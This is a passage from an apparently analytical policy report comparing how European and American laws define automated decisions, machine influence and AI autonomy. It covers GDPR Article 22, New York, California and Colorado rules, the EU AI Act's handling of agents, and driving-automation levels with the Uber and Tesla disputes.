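The Council moved towards them. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the fact that the February text appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The May draft, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the phrase "right not to be subject". Truth on the Market, which favours looser rules, notes that this preserves the prohibition in principle that the Court endorsed in *SCHUFA*, but regrets that the clarification about contracts survives only in Recital 38.

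That recital may matter because, although a recital can't override an article, courts use recitals to interpret unclear words, and "necessary" is unclear. The Court relied on the GDPR's own preamble when it interpreted Article 22 in *SCHUFA*. Under the recital, a company can automate a decision even if a human could make it, but should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The bank might therefore get much of what the Commission offered it, with less certainty about when.

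Truth on the Market also criticizes the draft for having the EDPB specify criteria for decisions based on profiling. This is less of a change than it sounds, because the EDPB is already responsible for issuing guidelines on that subject under Article 70 of the GDPR. It could use those guidelines to require evidence that reviewers catch mistakes, without waiting for an amendment.

The European Parliament is still divided over the package. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. *Ranking*, by noyb, an Austrian privacy group that opposes much of the package, graded the amendments and found the centre-right European People's Party the most inclined to weaken privacy rights, while the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left mostly proposed to strengthen them. Until the institutions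 agree, Article 22 remains as it was in 2018. Both the Commission's proposal and the Council's May draft keep the word "solely" without defining it, so the courts would still have to decide how much a person must do.

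## "Substantially replace": tests of a machine's influence in American law

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a person took a real part in a decision. Several American laws instead apply only if a machine's output carries enough weight in the decision. The organisation using the tool, often called the deployer, must judge that weight to know whether it has any duties under these laws.

American drafters have tried many wordings, which the table lists roughly from widest to narrowest. One of the widest, quoted in *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019), comes from a 2017 New York City law that set up a task force to survey the algorithms used by city agencies.

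| Wording | Where it appears | What is enough to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| "make or assist in making decisions" | New York City law on city agencies, 2017 | Any help |
| "facilitate" | California draft, 2023 | Any help |
| "assist, inform, or replace" | Colorado bill, 2025 | Any information a person uses |
| "substantial factor" | Colorado act, 2024 | Help that could change the outcome |
| "materially influence" | Colorado act, 2026 | A more than trivial role that affects the outcome |
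| "substantially facilitate" | California draft, 2024 | Being a key factor |
| "substantially assist or replace" | New York City hiring law, under its 2023 rules | Outweighing every other factor |
| "replace or substantially replace" | California final rules, 2025 | Lack of real human involvement |

New York's and California's tests can't be strictly ranked. If a careful manager reviews a score that outweighs everything else, the score meets New York's test but not California's. If the score counts equally with an interview and the manager doesn't know how to interpret it, it meets California's test but not New York's.

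### New York City's rule on weight

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers hiring and promotion software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and must publish the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75.

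The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially assist" in its final rule of 2023. As summarised by the National Law Review, a tool meets the definition if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the phrase, since a tool can assist a great deal without meeting any of these conditions.

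The condition about weight has odd results. Suppose one employer makes a software score worth 20 percent of a candidate's total and gives eight other criteria 10 percent each. The law applies because the score outweighs every other criterion. But if a second employer gives the score 49 percent and an interview 51 percent, the law does not apply.

A factor's stated weight can also differ greatly from its actual influence. If the second employer's interviewers dislike giving bad marks, they may score everyone between 78 and 82 out of 100, while the software's scores run from 20 to 95. The interview can then separate two candidates by at most 0.51 × 4, or about 2 points, and the software by up to 0.49 × 75, or about 37. The software largely determines the ranking, but the employer can still claim that the law doesn't apply. The easiest way to avoid the law is to move a few points of weight from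 the software's score to the interview.

The final rule did widen the definition in another respect by dropping a requirement that developers had refined the tool through cross-validation or with training and testing data, according to Byte Back, a law firm's blog. This brought in more kinds of software, but they still had to meet one of the three conditions.

### "Null compliance"

Enforcement began in July 2023, after two postponements. Lucas Wright and colleagues then had 155 students check whether 391 employers had published the audits and notices that the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices (*Null Compliance*, 2024).

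The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have given it too little weight for the law to apply. Someone looking at an employer's website can't distinguish these cases from a breach. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance.

Nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a worse result could also have published nothing, after giving the tool less weight in its decisions or concluding that the law did not cover it.

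In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the audit's finding that enforcement was "ineffective", partly because of poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one.

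The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI. Comptroller DiNapoli's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), added that applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. The department promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. More inspections would help, but an inspector would still have to reconstruct how much weight a score carried in decisions made months earlier. Local Law 144 does not require an employer that considers itself outside the law to record that weight.

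### California's move from "facilitate" to "replace"

In late 2023 the California Privacy Protection Agency, which writes and enforces rules under the state's consumer privacy act, published a draft covering technology that would "facilitate" human decision-making. Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology* reports that by November 2024 the wording was "substantially facilitate". The revised draft explained this phrase as using the technology's output as a key factor in a person's decision.

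Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency not to stifle the AI industry, according to the National Law Review. The final rules, which the agency's board adopted in July 2025, cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

The agency's staff estimated in May 2025 that the narrower rules would cost businesses $143 million in the first year, down from $834 million, and that about 90 percent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. Some of the reduction came from dropping duties on profiling for behavioural advertising rather than from the definition. According to IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*, board member Alastair Mactaggart stressed that the board could change the rules again if they proved unworkable.

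Under the final rules, a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses a tool's output to decide "without human involvement". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, must examine it along with any other relevant information, and must be free to reach a different decision based on that review. If all three are met, the tool falls outside the rules, even if the decision closely follows its output.

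The test of the machine's influence thus becomes a test of human involvement, similar to the one European regulators use. The bank employee who sees only a score and a coloured light before confirming each of 400 loan recommendations a day would fail the second condition. The experiments on automation bias suggest that a trained colleague who reads each file could satisfy all three conditions and still approve every mistake the software makes.

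From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the rules must tell people about the technology before using it on them, and the notice must describe the human's role in the decision. They must also let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools. But a business that decides it has enough human involvement doesn't have to give this notice, so the people affected can't check its description of the reviewer's role. The agency can challenge that judgement only if it learns about the tool.

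### Colorado's two acts

Colorado's first AI act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), applied to AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. An AI system's output qualified if it assisted in making the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome", which is a smaller role than the word "substantial" suggests. A score that a manager read and then ignored could arguably meet both conditions.

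The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 despite what EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) calls "reservations". A bill introduced in August 2025 would have replaced it with a law on systems used to "assist, inform, or replace" human decision-making, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, but the legislature agreed only to postpone the act from February to 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge was pending.

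Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new act drops the earlier duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. It keeps duties to disclose the use of a tool and maintain records, which only the attorney general can enforce, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

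The new act covers tools that "materially influence" a decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than trivial) and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes this as a higher bar than the 2024 test, which required only that the output could have altered the decision. The technology industry association CCIA (2026) complains that the bar is still significantly lower than California's.

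The legislature let the attorney general clarify the test by rule. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor", and it may qualify just because other information played a significantly larger role. Standard 2 stretches the ordinary meaning of de minimis, since a factor can be well above trivial without being substantial.

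Byte Back (2026) judged that Standard 2 would make it easier for companies to claim that a tool is outside the act. According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the department chose that version in its draft of 6 October. As in New York, officials narrowed the legislature's wording by defining it. The attorney general must adopt final rules before the act takes effect.

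### A presumption of influence

Both versions of the Colorado rules presume, against the company, that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the affected person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. An output that screens the information the decision-maker sees can also trigger the presumption. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

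Under Standard 2, the company can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information supporting the outcome, understood the subject and had authority to decide. These conditions resemble California's, but in Colorado the company must produce evidence of them.

Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, and some simple arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a tool and a careful reviewer each judge 90 percent of applications correctly, with independent mistakes. They will agree on

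0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent

of applications, even if the tool has no effect on the reviewer. If the reviewer looks at the output every time, the presumption applies to all of those decisions.

But nobody outside the company can tell this reviewer from one who copies the tool's answers most of the time. The company can, or can at least collect the evidence, so it makes sense to put the burden on the company. Standard 1 suggested a good way to collect that evidence, by having the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the tool's output. The company would then know how often the reviewer changed their mind after seeing it.

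### Spreadsheets, filters and rankings

Industry's main complaint about the wider wordings is that they cover too much. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that Standard 1 could cover virtually any output that a person reviews and agrees with. The Chamber also wants to exclude tools that only apply fixed rules set by people, such as an eligibility threshold.

An earlier draft of the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules counted a spreadsheet as automated decision-making technology if a business used it to run an analysis that decided who got promoted. The agency dropped the example, but the National Law Review notes that a spreadsheet or calculator can still count if it replaces human decision-making. The agency also removed all references to AI from the definition. One commenter feared that companies would then claim their algorithms were AI and therefore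 exempt. The agency replied that the rules apply regardless of the technology used.

Consumer groups answer that the laws are already limited. Consumer Reports (2025) pointed out that Colorado's 2024 act applied only where AI was a substantial factor in a decision affecting access to important opportunities such as jobs and education. The act's definition of "substantial factor" made that limit weak, but the limit to important opportunities excluded most office software. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the 2026 act also expressly excludes trivial and clerical uses and many routine technologies, including calculators and databases. In October 2026 EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in asking for stronger Colorado rules.

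The industry is right that nobody needs a legal notice about a spreadsheet that adds up interview marks, but simple tools can also make the whole decision. If software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 files, no person has considered the other 480. Colorado's presumption can cover those rejections because the software screened what the recruiter saw. California's rules should cover them too, since reading 20 files isn't human involvement in the other 480 decisions.

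Fixed cut-offs are a harder case. Standard 1 allowed a company to rebut the presumption by showing that it had based its decision on a documented, consistently applied factor such as a minimum grade average. AFSA (2026), which represents lenders, asked for the same treatment under Standard 2 for cut-offs based on late payments, bankruptcy or credit scores. According to Crenshaw, the October draft recognises consistently applied hard cut-offs. A lender can apply a rule about bankruptcy, which is a fact about the applicant, without relying on a machine's judgement. But a credit score is usually a computer's prediction, and a hard cut-off makes that prediction decisive. In *SCHUFA*, the EU's highest court treated a score that lenders relied on this heavily as itself an automated decision.

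The exclusion for tools that only summarise or organise information could also become a loophole. Instead of asking for scores, an employer could have a language model write a paragraph about each applicant. Since the August draft counts an opinion or characterisation as an inference, a paragraph that calls someone "exceptional" might still bring the tool within the act. A paragraph that leaves out the applicant's best job probably would not, although the omission could affect the result more.

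### Records and self-classification

An example in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) shows how much the wordings can differ. An employer rejects a candidate after weighing a software score equally with its employees' interview scores. The draft expects the employer to tell the candidate this. New York City's law normally wouldn't cover the same score, because it doesn't outweigh the other criteria. California's rules wouldn't cover it either if the people making the decision met the three conditions for human involvement.

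But a Colorado employer might decide that the score was de minimis and send no explanation. The candidate would know no more than in New York, even though Colorado's wording is wider. The company is the first to apply the test in all three places, and if its answer is mistaken or dishonest, the candidate usually has nothing to dispute. A duty to document the tool's role can therefore matter more than whether the law uses "substantially assist" or "materially influence".

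Colorado's presumption creates some pressure to keep records. The law firm Seyfarth expects that either standard could require organisations to preserve evidence of independent human judgement. But the pressure depends on how likely the attorney general is to investigate.

The state's older privacy rules regulate some risky profiling more directly. They distinguish solely automated processing, processing that a person reviews, and processing in which a person is more fully involved. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* require a company to document an assessment of the risks in all three cases, so it can't avoid the assessment by adding a reviewer.

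New York could have required every employer to publish which hiring software it uses and how much weight it gives the results, even if the employer considers itself outside Local Law 144. This would create some paperwork for employers with harmless tools, and some employers would describe their tools inaccurately. But the students could have looked for a statement from each of the 391 employers, and an inspector could have compared those statements with the software's settings.

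## One wide definition: "varying levels of autonomy" in the EU AI Act

The American laws on automated decisions are meant to cover only the systems with enough influence to matter. The EU's AI Act instead defines an AI system broadly enough to include nearly every degree of autonomy. Its later articles then set duties for some of those systems, mostly according to their use.

### From a list of techniques to a general description

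The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, did not mention autonomy in its definition. It defined an AI system as software developed with a technique listed in an annex and able to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by people. The annex included machine learning, but also statistical methods and optimisation. As *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) argued, this would have classified almost all software as AI. A spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales from a trend line, for example, uses a statistical method to produce a prediction.

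Other critics feared that the list would miss new techniques and that lawmakers could not update it fast enough. According to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026), the Council then replaced the annex with two recitals on machine learning and on methods based on logic and encoded knowledge. The recitals included logistic regression, a standard statistical method, under machine learning. The final definition has no list of methods and closely follows the wording of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

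The OECD mentions autonomy only to note that AI systems have different levels of it. The EU moved that note into the definition itself, so an AI system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".

### Seven elements

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide Article 3(1) into seven elements, and five of them exclude very little. The system must be machine-based, which covers even quantum and biological computers. It must have objectives, but these can be implicit. It must generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and the outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

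The autonomy element excludes hardly anything either. Recital 12 explains it as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", together with an ability to operate without human intervention. "Varying levels" describes a range without specifying a level. The Commission excludes only systems that run solely under full manual control. A program that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies if it produces the output by itself. The Commission also refers to a "reasonable" degree of independence but doesn't explain how much that is.

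All three versions of the bookkeeper's system therefore meet this element, including the chatbot that can't pay anything. The standing order for the rent would meet it too, since it runs every month without anyone's help. The standing order falls outside the Act only because an AI system must also infer from its input how to generate its outputs. To infer, a system must derive a model or algorithm from data or reason from knowledge that people have encoded. Software that only carries out rules defined solely by people does not infer in this sense. Poretschkin concludes that autonomy is secondary in the definition, because conventional software can have it too.

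This makes coverage depend on how a system was built, regardless of its effects on people. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) gives the example of a system that decides which refugees receive asylum. If the system learned its method from data, the Act covers it. If programmers wrote the method themselves, the Act may not, even though a refusal affects the applicant in the same way. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) reports a similar concern that fixed scoring and eligibility rules would stay out of the EU's database of high-risk systems. Article 22 of the GDPR avoids this gap because it applies to solely automated decisions by any kind of program.

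### Is a credit score AI?

Credit scoring shows how hard it is to tell where inference begins. Annex III of the Act lists it among the high-risk uses, but lenders often do it with logistic regression. This method estimates the chance that an applicant will avoid default as

1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …))

where each *x* is a fact about the applicant and each *w* is a weight. An analyst chooses the form of the equation, and a computer finds the values of *b* and the weights that best fit past loans.

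Lenders then convert the weights into points on a scorecard. On one of Poretschkin's scorecards, an applicant who has never paid 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points, and one who has done so at least twice loses 29. Every 20 points double the odds of avoiding default, so the 37-point difference divides the odds by 2^(37/20), or about 3.6. That would lower a 93 percent chance of avoiding default to about 79 percent, which could easily decide whether an applicant gets a loan.

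When the Commission first released its guidelines in February 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) of the news service MLex reported that they excluded logistic regression, as banks had asked. The text is less clear. It excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that regression is outside the Act only in that context. The Commission adds that the excluded models have the capacity to infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. This conflicts with Recital 12, under which the capacity to infer does go beyond basic data processing.

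Poretschkin proposes five levels. At Level 0, people fix every rule. At Level 1, the system learns only the weights in an equation that people chose. At Level 2, it uses data to select among options that people listed in advance. At Level 3, it builds the structure of the decision from data, as in a decision tree, and at Level 4, a neural network also learns its own way of representing the input. If the Commission meant to exclude regression, Level 1 is outside the Act, Level 3 is inside, and Level 2 is uncertain. But fitting weights to data could also count as deriving a model from data, in which case Level 1 would be inside too.

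To test the scheme, Poretschkin built two scorecards from a dataset of 150,000 borrowers. For one, an algorithm divided variables such as income into bands and chose which variables to use, while for the other, people did both by hand. Both scorecards then used logistic regression, but the first also involved Levels 2 and 3, so it has a much stronger claim to be AI. A bank could therefore try to avoid being covered by the Act by paying an analyst to draw the income bands, even if its applicants got much the same scores as before.

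CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a digital rights group, wants regression-based systems to stay under the high-risk rules when they affect credit, insurance prices or welfare. This is the better result because the Act lists credit scoring by name.

The guidelines also exclude sorting a database, drawing charts and forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. They exclude a chess program that searches ahead using a scoring rule its programmers wrote, but cover early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which apply knowledge that doctors supplied. The Commission treats many years of use as one sign that a technique is basic, although an old method can do as much harm as a new one.

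Two law firm blogs criticized the guidelines. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic behind the examples. Technology's Legal Edge's *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025) pointed out that a single neuron in a neural network does much the same arithmetic as a linear regression. No particular number of neurons turns statistics into AI, so "infers" has the same problem of degree as "autonomy".

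Mistakes at this boundary often do little harm, because the Commission expects the Act to impose no duties for the vast majority of AI systems. However, everyone who provided or used an AI system did have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced this to a duty to take measures that support such knowledge. Lawmakers had found that the original duty did not suit all the organisations that the wide definition covered, particularly small ones.

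### How the Act classifies an agent

The Act does not define AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models as "sufficient to cover AI agents". The duties that apply to an agent then depend mainly on its intended purpose and the model it runs on.

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and policing. The intended purpose is the use that the company supplying the system (the provider) describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to common types of agent. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that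 checks invoices and triggers payments is not, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness.

This works for an agent with one job, but a general office assistant might both rank job applicants and pay invoices. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would treat such an assistant as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising promotes those uses.

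Under the draft, the European Commission would not let a provider avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, because a reviewer does not change the system's purpose. Splitting the work among several agents would not avoid the category either, because officials would assess linked agents together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

Human involvement can still help show that a system qualifies for one of the exemptions in Article 6(3), such as those for narrow procedural tasks and preparatory tasks. Software that detects duplicate documents in visa files could be exempt. Software that recommends an outcome in a particular case could not qualify for the preparatory task exemption, and software that profiles people could not qualify for any of them.

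The easiest way for a provider to avoid the high-risk rules is to exclude high-risk uses in all its documents. If a customer then has the assistant rank job applicants, Article 25 makes the customer the provider, with all a provider's duties. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the 2026 amendments require the original provider to help by supplying technical documents, details of known failure modes and access for testing. But it doesn't have to help if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The same wording could free a provider from both the high-risk duties and the duty to help. A small employer would then be responsible for a system it did not build and cannot properly inspect.

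The company that supplies the underlying model has separate duties. The Commission can designate a model below the training compute threshold as posing systemic risk, and it says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive in that decision. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for testing such models with tools and as parts of larger systems. They must also assess four specified risks, including loss of control.

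### Whether this covers what makes agents risky

Nannini and colleagues argue that an AI agent satisfies every element of the definition in Article 3(1). The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks before each action and one that never asks, so lawmakers don't have to amend the definition for each new design. Providers of high-risk agents must arrange human oversight, and the Commission expects them to take the agent's level of autonomy into account. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

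Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents are AI systems, but object that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks when it goes on the market. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. These failures occurred over a long series of actions, and Annex III does not list running a vending machine among its uses.

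The high-risk rules would fit such an agent poorly even if they applied. They require an appropriate level of accuracy, but many of an agent's tasks have no correct answer. Osmond and Jego add that an agent chooses its own intermediate steps, so its developer can't foresee them all when stating its intended purpose. They think regulators should look at the permissions and tools that developers give an agent.

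Nannini and colleagues are right that the definition covers agents, but meeting it brings few duties by itself. The high-risk rules cover a program that ranks CVs, even if it can't act on its rankings, but may not cover an agent that can irreversibly send €50,000 overnight. This difference is defensible in a law meant to protect people's rights, since a rejected applicant may lose more than a company that overpays a supplier. But the high-risk rules don't address the harm an agent can do through its power to act, unless that power serves a listed use.

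The 2026 amendments contain a test that might suit agents better. They ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to make such images, and also systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A provider can't avoid the second part by describing a different purpose. A similar rule could require safeguards on any agent that might foreseeably make large, irreversible payments.

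### Guidance on agents and the delayed timetable

*How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission in September 2025 how it would regulate agents. The reply from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, raised doubts about whether agents always count as AI systems, according to MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*. The Commission currently says they "typically" do, but describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

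The high-risk rules are not yet in force either. The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It moved the start of the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervision. The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude some AI, such as systems that only assist users or improve a product's performance.

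Transparency duties for agents that deal with people began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission plans to adopt its final guidelines on high-risk systems by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). Like the guidelines on the definition, they will not bind the courts, so how the Act treats a general office assistant will remain unsettled until judges rule on it.

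### Official descriptions of agents elsewhere

Several public bodies have described agentic AI more directly. The table also includes an older American statute on electronic contracts and NIST, the American standards institute, whose main AI framework does not define agents separately.

| Body or law | Term | Features it relies on | What depends on the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Agentic AI | A language model combined with tools, which can plan, act and learn | No separate duty |
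| European Data Protection Supervisor | Agentic AI | Broad goals, planning, tools, memory and coordination of several agents | No separate duty |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | AI system | Outputs for given objectives, with varying levels of autonomy | Voluntary advice |
| Singapore's framework of January 2026 | Agentic AI | Planning and acting over several steps towards an objective | Voluntary advice |
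| US E-SIGN Act of 2000 | Electronic agent | Acting without a person's review | The validity of contracts |

The British regulator worries that companies will define their agents' purposes too broadly and give the agents more personal data than they need. It acknowledges that agentic AI has no formal legal definition. But ordinary data protection law already restricts both practices, so a company can't avoid the restrictions by calling its agent something else.

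The European Data Protection Supervisor uses the term "agentic AI" only for a system that coordinates several agents. Osmond and Jego object that a single agent with tools already has the features that matter. The narrow usage is harmless as long as no legal duty depends on it, but if a law adopted it, a company could avoid that law by giving all the work to one agent.

Singapore's framework comes closest to what Osmond and Jego recommend. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data in advance, and to decide when a person must approve its actions. NIST's definition of an AI system is even wider than the EU's, because it does not require the system to infer anything. But NIST's framework is voluntary, so its wider definition places no legal obligations on companies.

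The E-SIGN Act, by contrast, gives its term legal force. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts "without review or action by an individual" at the time. A contract is not invalid merely because such an agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. This definition would cover both the standing order for the rent and the overnight payment agent. That breadth does no harm in a law that only protects the validity of contracts, but a safety law with the same definition would apply its duties to every automatic rent payment.

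## Ladders of autonomy levels: cars and AI agents

A wide definition covers every degree of autonomy and leaves later clauses to distinguish between them, while a ladder of levels divides the scale into several parts so that a legislature can attach separate duties to each. For example, a company might have to keep a log if its agent only drafts payments, add a spending limit if the agent pays after a person approves, and also carry insurance if the agent pays without asking. Such a law is still bumpy in Kolber's sense, but the duties increase in several small steps instead of one large one.

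### The six levels of driving automation

The best-known ladder comes from SAE International, an engineering association whose standard J3016 sorts driving systems into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and takes over whenever necessary |
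| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Need not watch the road, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and can stop safely by itself | Need not respond |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Need not respond |

Lawmakers care most about the step from level 2 to level 3, where the system takes over watching the road. A level 3 driver may read a newspaper, if the law allows, until the car signals the driver to step in, while reading at level 2 neglects the driver's duty to watch the road.

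J3016 assigns levels according to the manufacturer's design intent, including the role it gives the driver, rather than how well the car drives. A car is level 2 if the manufacturer tells drivers to watch the road constantly and level 3 if it lets them read until an alarm sounds, even if the software is the same. In 2023 California let Mercedes-Benz offer a level 3 system that worked only on certain highways, in heavy traffic, at up to 40 miles per hour, whereas Tesla's level 2 software can drive through a city.

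### Uber's monitored test cars

California's 2012 statute, reproduced by LegiScan, covers technology that can drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Companies need a permit to test it on public roads. In December 2016 Uber began running self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. Uber argued that its cars were not autonomous under the statute, because an employee sat at the wheel of each car and monitored it.

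Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, called this argument "textually plausible but contextually untenable" in Robohub's *Uber must follow California’s laws* (2016). Smith had pointed out a drafting flaw in the statute before California adopted it. The testing provisions require a person to monitor a vehicle that, by definition, doesn't need monitoring. But companies test cars to find out whether they can drive unmonitored, so on Uber's reading the testing rules would not have covered any test car.

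Uber also compared its cars to Teslas running Autopilot, which drivers were supposed to supervise too. Smith replied that Uber called its cars self-driving and had put them on the road to develop the technology, whereas Tesla's customers mainly wanted to get somewhere.

A week after the launch, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. Uber moved its tests to Arizona and obtained a California permit the following March. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the employee who should have been watching the road had been looking at her phone.

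The DMV has since rewritten its definition twice. California DMV (2018) removed the phrase about monitoring and described a test vehicle as one that performs the driving task under a person's continuous supervision. In April 2026, California DMV's *Order to Adopt* extended the definition to vehicles "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at SAE levels 3 to 5. It also confirms that the definition still covers a test vehicle when a monitor is present. A company trying to build a self-driving car can therefore no longer avoid the definition by pointing to what its car cannot yet do.

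### Tesla's level 2 software

Tesla told the DMV that its Full Self-Driving package was "representative of SAE L2", according to The Car Guide's *Tesla Admits Full Self-Driving is Just Level-2 Autonomy*. The DMV agreed after watching several demonstrations and consulting experts at the University of California, Berkeley. Its director, Steve Gordon, added in a letter quoted in techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter* that Tesla would need permits if the software's capabilities later met the legal definition.

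Tesla gave its customers a different impression. From May 2021 its website advertised a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California DMV announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

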